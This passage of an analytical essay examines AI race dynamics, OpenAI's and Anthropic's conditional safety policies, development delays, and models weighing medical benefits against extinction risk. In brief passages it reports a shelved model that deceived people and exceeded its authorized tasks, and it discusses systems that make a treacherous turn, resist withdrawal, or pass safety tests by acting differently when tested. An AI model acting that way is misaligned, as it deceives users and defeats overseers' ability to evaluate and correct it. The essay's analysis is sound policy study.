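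An example shows how these two conditions interact. Suppose the leading developer's system would carry a 15 percent risk. If the developer steps back, superintelligence is delayed by six months, and each extra month of safety research lowers the risk by half a percentage point, or 3 points in total. If its successor's system would have carried a 20 percent risk without the delay, the risk is now 17 percent, which is higher than if the leader had continued. But if the successor is nearly as careful, with a risk of 16 percent before the delay, the risk falls to 13 percent, and stepping back has made the outcome safer.

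In Gan's model, one company's restraint helps but is not enough. When one of the three companies adopts the common speed limit alone, the other two slow down only part of the way, and risk falls by 27 percent of the amount it would if all three were limited. In other versions of the model, the rivals speed up instead, which can happen when the prize for leading is small compared with what each company would have anyway.

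The "someone else" argument is therefore strongest for a leader that is safer than whoever would replace it. It is weaker for a newcomer, which adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent. The argument is also easy to misuse, because every developer can believe it is more careful than all the rest, and at most one of them can be right.

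### When competition rewards safety

Companies compete on safety as well as speed. Customers may prefer a system they can trust, good researchers may refuse to work at a reckless company, and a reputation for care can bring contracts and political goodwill. If safety wins business, rivals have to match it, a dynamic Amodei calls a race to the top.

The two-developer game can include this effect by subtracting a penalty for lost customers and staff from the payoff of a developer who rushes, whether or not there is a disaster. With D at 100, rushing gains a developer 29 against a careful rival and 32 against one who rushes. A penalty above 32, about a third of the prize, therefore makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. Customers and staff don't have to value safety above everything else to impose a penalty of that size.

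Whether competition encourages safety depends on what customers can see and whom the harm affects. A business will quickly drop an AI system that leaks its files or deletes its data. But it can't easily tell whether the developer cut short its tests for deception, and it bears only a tiny part of any danger to humanity as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

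Employees are better placed than customers to enforce high standards, because they can see what happens inside a company and could be among the victims of a catastrophe. But a company may attract people who think the danger is exaggerated, and employees who own shares have some of the same reasons to hurry as their employers.

Competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, and the larger that advantage, the more likely both firms are to release too soon. But if the two systems are similar and private tests reveal little, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a system once it proves unsafe, as it could with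 most products, but a superintelligence might make a treacherous turn after its release and resist withdrawal.

The race to the top should therefore be strongest where failures are frequent, visible and survivable, where they hurt paying customers, and where latecomers can still do good business. Much of today's market for AI assistants fits this description fairly well. The pressure to take risks should be stronger where the first company to arrive gets most of the reward, where cutting precautions saves a lot of time, and where the worst outcome is rare and falls mostly on other people. A company could easily face both pressures at once, becoming more careful with its customers' data while taking greater risks with its most powerful unreleased models.

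Analysts disagree about how much a developer would gain by reaching advanced AI first. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor argue that AI competition has no finish line. They say that knowledge leaks, so moving ahead often helps competitors catch up, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a leader in front. If they are right, developers have less to gain by rushing than many of these models assume. Choi and colleagues list reasons to expect a larger advantage. A leader collects more data from its users, who find it hard to switch once a system has adapted to their habits, and it can use its better AI to build the next model sooner. This last advantage would grow if AI's self-improvement began to compound, so the reward for rushing could be greatest when mistakes are hardest to correct.

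## Commercial and national pressure in practice

The race models predict that developers will accept more danger when they have a lot to lose by falling behind. To see whether real companies do this, we need to know what they would lose by delaying and what they did when safety work required a delay.

### What a delay costs

OpenAI has to grow quickly to pay for what it has promised to buy. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has struggled to raise $20 billion from investors. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), reports that OpenAI originally sought $30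 billion.

OpenAI has committed to spend $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly four times its current annual revenue each year. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, reported in August that OpenAI could not cancel about $665 billion of these purchases and did not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030.

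Anthropic is in better financial shape but has made promises of similar size. Most of the table's figures come from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. The figure for OpenAI's quarterly loss comes from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
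|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Operating result for that quarter | loss of $13.5 billion | adjusted profit of 11% of revenue |
| Funds on hand | $130 billion | $131 billion, before its share offering |
| Commitments for computing power | $750 billion | about $800 billion |
| Public share offering | expected in 2027 | November 2026 |

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

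AI companies must pay for computing power whether or not they have a better model to sell, and their customers can leave quickly. Many businesses pay to use AI models in their own software, and Huxiu puts OpenAI's share of that spending at 5.9 percent after the release of GPT-6.2 in November, compared with 23.9 percent at the same point after GPT-6. Such swings support the view that no AI company can count on keeping a lead. They also make each new release more urgent, because a company can lose much of its business within months.

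But a hurried release doesn't help if customers dislike the result. Early testers publicly criticized GPT-6.2 even though it was new. A short delay would not ruin either company. OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years at this year's rate of spending. A delay would more immediately threaten its growth, and therefore the price investors will pay for its shares in 2027.

Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power to demand speed. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder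 for the company to raise money and keep employees who own shares.

In the prospectus, Anthropic was also unusually frank about a risk externality. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so any damage beyond that falls on other people and gives its shareholders no extra financial reason to be careful.

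### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy for handling the most serious risks, and both policies allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities in certain dangerous areas until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

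When it published this version in April 2025, OpenAI also announced an exception. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
- It would "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment".
- It would check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
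- It would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective".

The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. Its third condition makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model may add little risk. But a misaligned system is dangerous whatever else is on the market. If two systems each carry an independent 10 percent risk of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one alone. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against misalignment.

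In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

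The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has made some further commitments that apply when "we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

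Anthropic justifies giving up its promise with a version of the "someone else" argument. It says that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But it also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected rivals to be reckless, before any rival had forced the choice on it.

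The two policies differ most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous, so secrecy helps keep the requirements in place. Anthropic's additional commitments take effect only once it is confident that its rivals are being careful, so secrecy makes those commitments less likely to apply. Each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met, at a time when it may badly want to proceed.

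Anthropic's separate lists also show that it promises less than it considers necessary. It recommends that developers of AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research make a strong case that even thieves backed by the most capable states could not steal and misuse a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which may not achieve that level of protection. This gap already matters if Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

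Conditional promises can still be useful. In the middle range of the two-developer game, where the outcome depends on trust, such a promise could reassure a rival that can check it.

There is less evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. OpenAI says in its framework that it can now release better models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with periodic deeper examinations. The release schedule has evidently influenced how OpenAI tests, but this doesn't necessarily mean it tests each model less thoroughly, since an automated test can cover more cases than a person could. Relying on automated tests does make it more important to know whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

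### Decisions to wait

OpenAI has held back its models at its own expense at least twice, which shows that competition does not always override safety. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Kahn (2026) reports. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

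The decision may have cost OpenAI revenue, which stopped growing at about the time the new model would have appeared. Reports mostly attribute this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out only on November 17, so it can't explain the lack of growth in the weeks before.

Still, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back, since customers would soon have noticed an agent that lied or exceeded its instructions. The decision shows that OpenAI will miss a release date over an alignment problem. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were very profitable and its faults were hard for customers to see.

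Anthropic's delay is a better test because it involved no faulty product. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

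Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement slightly.

### How six weeks can become three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

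The figure comes from the project's model of AI progress and assumes that pretraining is delayed while other research and development continues. During the six weeks, researchers can keep running experiments, improving training methods and getting more out of existing models. Pretraining then benefits from what they have learned. A loss of two to three days out of 42 is about 5 to 7 percent of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made in that time.

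Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The model's results also depend on how much progress comes from research and how much from larger training runs, which is uncertain. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about seven for a six-week pause in pretraining to delay progress by even three weeks.

The 14-day wait sounds smaller but could matter more, because it applies to one model after another. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

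A fixed wait has a greater effect as progress speeds up. In the simple model of self-improvement with *r* at 2, the first doubling of software takes six months and the tenth takes eight days. Adding 14 days to each makes the first about 8 percent longer and the tenth nearly three times as long. The real policy would have less effect if many improvements came from models too similar to their predecessors to trigger a new wait.

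Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that applying such a rule to every incremental improvement from January 2027 would delay the two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges.

These estimates measure only the delay in capabilities. Six weeks of work on security could do more good than the delay, particularly if it stopped someone from stealing the model. But the estimates suggest that Anthropic gave up less than Amodei's description implies. If its research was delayed by only a few days, its technical position relative to its rivals probably changed little, although it may have to wait longer before it can sell a new product.

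Anthropic could have a more ambitious pause in mind for later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, racing ahead may allow only a very short pause.

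Anthropic's statements to investors are consistent with a limited commitment to slowing down. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will accept independent evaluators unilaterally but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei has called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement or understanding, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic stops short of full automation, but if it expects to lose without more automation, it has a strong incentive to keep moving closer to full automation.

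### The United States and China

American policy has openly treated AI as a contest. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, it said the policy environment had shifted toward competitiveness.

The government has also put pressure on Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or stay away.

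The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy and public services. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from July 2025, calls for international cooperation on AI safety. Neither document describes a race to superintelligence or sets a target for building it.

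This is weak evidence about what China's leaders would do if they thought superintelligence was close, since a government can keep its most sensitive plans secret. Chinese companies are strong competitors. Zhang mentions the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek among the pressures on OpenAI, which cut the price of one of its models by 80 percent in July 2026. But competition to sell cheap, capable AI is different from a state program to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

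The argument for an American race depends on how likely China is to build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a 20 percent chance that China will build it outweighs a 10 percent risk of losing control of an American one. The argument fails if China's chance is really below 10 percent. American leaders who exaggerate China's determination could therefore take a risk that is unjustified even by their own values.

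Amodei notes that in September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This suggests that both governments see some danger they have reason to manage together. It is poor evidence that either country has slowed down, because rivals can cooperate on accidents and still race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

How much competition with China limits American caution depends on how long the American lead is and how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can use other means, such as export controls, to hold China back. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On that view, the United States would probably need China's agreement.

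Neither position explains why American companies can't slow down together for a few weeks or months. When Amodei defends the length of his six-week delay, the closest competitors he mentions are American, and one government could in principle restrain them all.

### Rivalry as an excuse

Companies that say competition forces them to keep building may also profit from saying so. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes this case against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

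Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's September plan for pacing would benefit Anthropic. A rule requiring all developers to adopt tests Anthropic already uses would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. Amodei compares the independent evaluators he wants inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are backed by law. He expects evaluators without legal backing to be outmatched by better-paid company staff, or to hope to join them. He thinks they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron.

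The share offering is an imperfect test of Amodei's sincerity, because someone who believed that the most careful company should stay ahead would also want the $81.3 billion. Karpf's point about regulation is stronger because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Even a sincere executive will more easily notice the public benefits of a rule when it hurts competitors.

Some of Amodei's positions are harder to explain as a bid for advantage. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports his view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Such rules would expose Anthropic to real costs, although a very rich company could bear them more easily than a small one.

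Mowshowitz also disputes the idea that Anthropic must lead in order to make other companies safer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set a good example without being first, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. This is a bad bargain if the resulting safety standards are inadequate, as he believes they are.

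In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The second criticism is fair to the industry as a whole but less fair to any single employee or company, since none can make the others stop.

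An honest company caught in a race would say much the same things as a cynical one that benefits from it. They should behave differently under a rule that binds all developers equally, with the honest company accepting a real loss of speed and the cynical one looking for exemptions or saying that the time isn't right. No leading developer has yet had to operate under a binding limit on development speed, so this remains untested.

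### What would change without rivals

Three decisions are the clearest cases of developers accepting more risk because of competition. Without competitors, Anthropic would have had no stated reason to abandon its promise to pause, OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals would be pointless, and Anthropic's refusal to pace development unilaterally would be hard to defend. The first two cases rest on the companies' own explanations.

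The spending is less clear evidence of competitive pressure. A company with no rivals might still buy huge amounts of computing power to serve customers and build better models. But it could buy more slowly, and it wouldn't fear losing customers to another company's new release. Once it had signed the contracts, it would still face pressure to earn money.

Competition does not explain why Anthropic accepted a damaging fight with its own government over surveillance and weapons. It also explains the six-week delay poorly, unless the delay was mainly meant to earn a reputation for care. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 fits a competitive market in which customers punish unreliable products. Developers evidently have some freedom to hold back, and they have used it mostly for short delays or when the problem was obvious.

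These companies also have reasons other than rivalry to build advanced AI. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so he continues even though he doesn't think the danger is negligible. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that people can't build AI safely. Only one of his reasons for not pausing, the fear of authoritarian states, depends on rivals. He would still have a reason to build AI without them, because he expects it to bring benefits.

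## The humanitarian case for continuing

The benefits Amodei most often mentions are medical. In his September 2026 essay calling for slower development, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Someone who thinks this way can accept that AI is dangerous and still want to build it soon, because people will die while they wait for it.

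Amodei explained these hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do a biologist's whole job, from inventing new methods to telling people or laboratory robots which experiments to run. Amodei argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of them could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

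Amodei's central prediction, which Lockwood quotes, is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei hopes for, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, and in a passage on the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei suggests that it could double again, to 150. He also hopes for much faster economic growth, including in poor countries.

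He admits that these are guesses, and he doesn't expect an overnight transformation, because cells grow at their own speed, human trials take years, and intelligence can't always make up for missing data. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

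### The bleeding world

Bostrom described the general form of this argument in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thinks it plausible that people face more danger from their own inventions than from natural disasters such as meteor strikes. But this assumes that the world isn't losing a great deal of value while it waits for better technology. Bostrom calls the possibility of such a loss the "bleeding world hypothesis". If it is true, natural processes such as aging could by default do more harm than new technology.

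He gives five examples of how the world might be bleeding. People now alive are dying, mostly of old age, and losing the chance of much better lives. People are suffering in ways that better technology could prevent. Natural disasters or other outside causes might destroy civilization before it reaches its potential, and this risk adds up over time. Unknown physics might offer a way to create value extremely fast, for instance by starting new universes full of happy inhabitants, so any delay would lose a vast amount of it. Other superintelligent beings might want humanity to reach some stage soon and care less about it as time passes. The first two examples rest on familiar facts, while the last two are highly speculative.

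### What a year's delay costs

INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French institute for population research, gives a world population of 8.3 billion in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives a total of about 63.6 million deaths a year, or 174,000 a day.

Let d be the share of living people who die each year, and let f be the share of those deaths that advanced AI would prevent. Delaying AI by a year then costs d × f of the people now alive. If the extra year of safety work lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by Δ, it saves an expected share Δ of them. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if

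Δ > d × f.

If AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year saves lives on balance only if the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.77 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 9.23 percent. If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths, the threshold is 0.19 points. Both thresholds are slightly too high, because AI can't save anyone if it kills everyone first. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the first threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.62 points.

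This calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose AI would give each of them 10 more years, and the average person alive today has 40 years left. Extinction would then take four times as many years from each person as an ordinary death does, and the break-even figure would again be 0.19 points. But if AI could make old people young again, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.77 points.

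Discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits, usually favors waiting. A one-year delay postpones a possible catastrophe as well as the possible cures, so everyone gets another year of ordinary life before facing the risk. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this lowers the break-even figure by about 0.3 points. However, if life after AI would be far better than life now, someone who discounts later benefits also has a strong reason to want it sooner.

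Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. Suppose humanity could have a million good years ahead of it. Starting the better future a year late loses about one-millionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by just 0.0001 percentage points. That threshold rises if other causes, such as engineered pandemics, might end humanity during the wait. If they carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and AI would remove it, the delay has to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points.

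| Assumptions | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and all deaths count equally | 0.77 points |
| AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 0.19 points |
| AI would prevent every death, but only add 10 years to each life it saves | 0.19 points |
| Humanity has a million years ahead, and all of them count equally | 0.0001 points |
| The same, but AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1 points |

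*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger from AI with other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they are in charge.

All of these figures are small compared with the reduction in risk that some people expect from extra time. Amodei thinks one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If two years cut a 10 percent risk in half, they would save an expected 5 percent of the people now alive. Even if AI would have prevented every death during those two years, waiting would lead to the deaths of about 1.5 percent of them. On those numbers, concern for patients is a reason to slow down.

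### Bostrom's surgery patient

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die waiting.

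Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises life expectancy when the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

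(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be as high as 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent.

People can also build it later, so Bostrom works out how long they should wait. Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. His solution amounts to waiting as long as

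r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how much a year of safety work lowers the risk, and the right side is roughly how many lives are lost by waiting that year. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay when future years count as much as present ones. A yearly reduction of 10 percent lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent after a year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
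|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow. In one cell of the table, people should accept a 50 percent chance of extinction immediately because waiting would hardly improve their odds.

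This model overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay by a factor of more than three. Bostrom gets an average of 40 remaining years by assuming that 2.5 percent of people die every year, but the real figure is 0.77 percent, because most people have a low risk of dying for decades and a much higher one in old age. Using 0.77 percent in the same formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The right answer is somewhat shorter, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Still, the correction makes a big difference in the cases that matter most, where the risk is moderate and safety research makes steady progress.

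Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after AI is also twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 72 percent. Risk aversion has less effect. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. With the degree of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics, a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning. But the same risk aversion lowers the 97 percent figure only to 93, because the possible gain in lifespan is so much larger than a doubling.

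With all three additions, if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, people who start with a risk of 50 percent or more should wait to launch until it falls to about 21 percent. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 4 percent.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk of launching a system today would be 20 percent, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once AGI arrives. If people could choose how fast to develop it, the best plan would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI as soon as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

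This advice depends on the final pause being as productive as he assumes. Bostrom also models safety tests, assuming that a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 80 percent of the time. But a system preparing a treacherous turn would pass almost every time, so a developer could hurry to the pause, run the tests and learn very little. The competitive developers described earlier might not pause at all. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves imply any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm.

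### Wealth, risk aversion and Jones's model

Stanford economist Charles Jones finds much less risk acceptable when he considers gains in wealth instead of lifespan. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction therefore costs about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so using AI is worthwhile. At a 2 percent risk, the cost would be 12 percent, and using AI would not be worthwhile at all.

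As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and eventually they should stop taking the risk. How soon depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years. By then they would be 57 percent richer, at a total risk of 4 percent.

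The difference is so large because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. If death has a value of 0 and an average American's present life has a value of 6, then with γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of life only to 7. Nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven (about 14 percent) chance of death for that gain. Ordinary economic growth would provide part of the gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 percent.

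In his second model, all the risk comes at once, when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
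| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth much more than infinite wealth. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so they can directly offset the years people might lose to extinction. Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing because they would justify accepting almost any risk of extinction, short of certainty, in exchange for infinite wealth. If he is right, economic growth is a weak reason for people in rich countries to accept much risk, and the humanitarian argument depends mainly on medicine.

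Bostrom's model also includes risk aversion, but it applies to length and quality of life, and its coefficient (γ) is only 0.26. The two economic models' conclusions therefore differ less than they seem to. Large risks can be acceptable in both models if AI greatly extends life, but only small ones are acceptable in Jones's model if AI mostly makes people richer.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, and notes that waiting while safety improves may be better. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

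### Cures from safer AI

People may not need superintelligence to get many of these medical benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize and poses no risk of taking over the world. The loss from delay therefore includes only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and safer AI could not. If superintelligence would prevent 80 percent of deaths and safer AI could prevent 50 percent, the loss from a year without superintelligence is 30 percent of 0.77, or 0.23 percentage points.

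Amodei answers that biology needs more than better data analysis, and he expects the large gains to come from AI that can plan and direct research as a whole. An AI with such general abilities is more dangerous than AlphaFold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he concedes that the "country of geniuses" he hopes will cure diseases would also have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But his AI is still well short of MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people, so someone could support building the first and oppose building the second.

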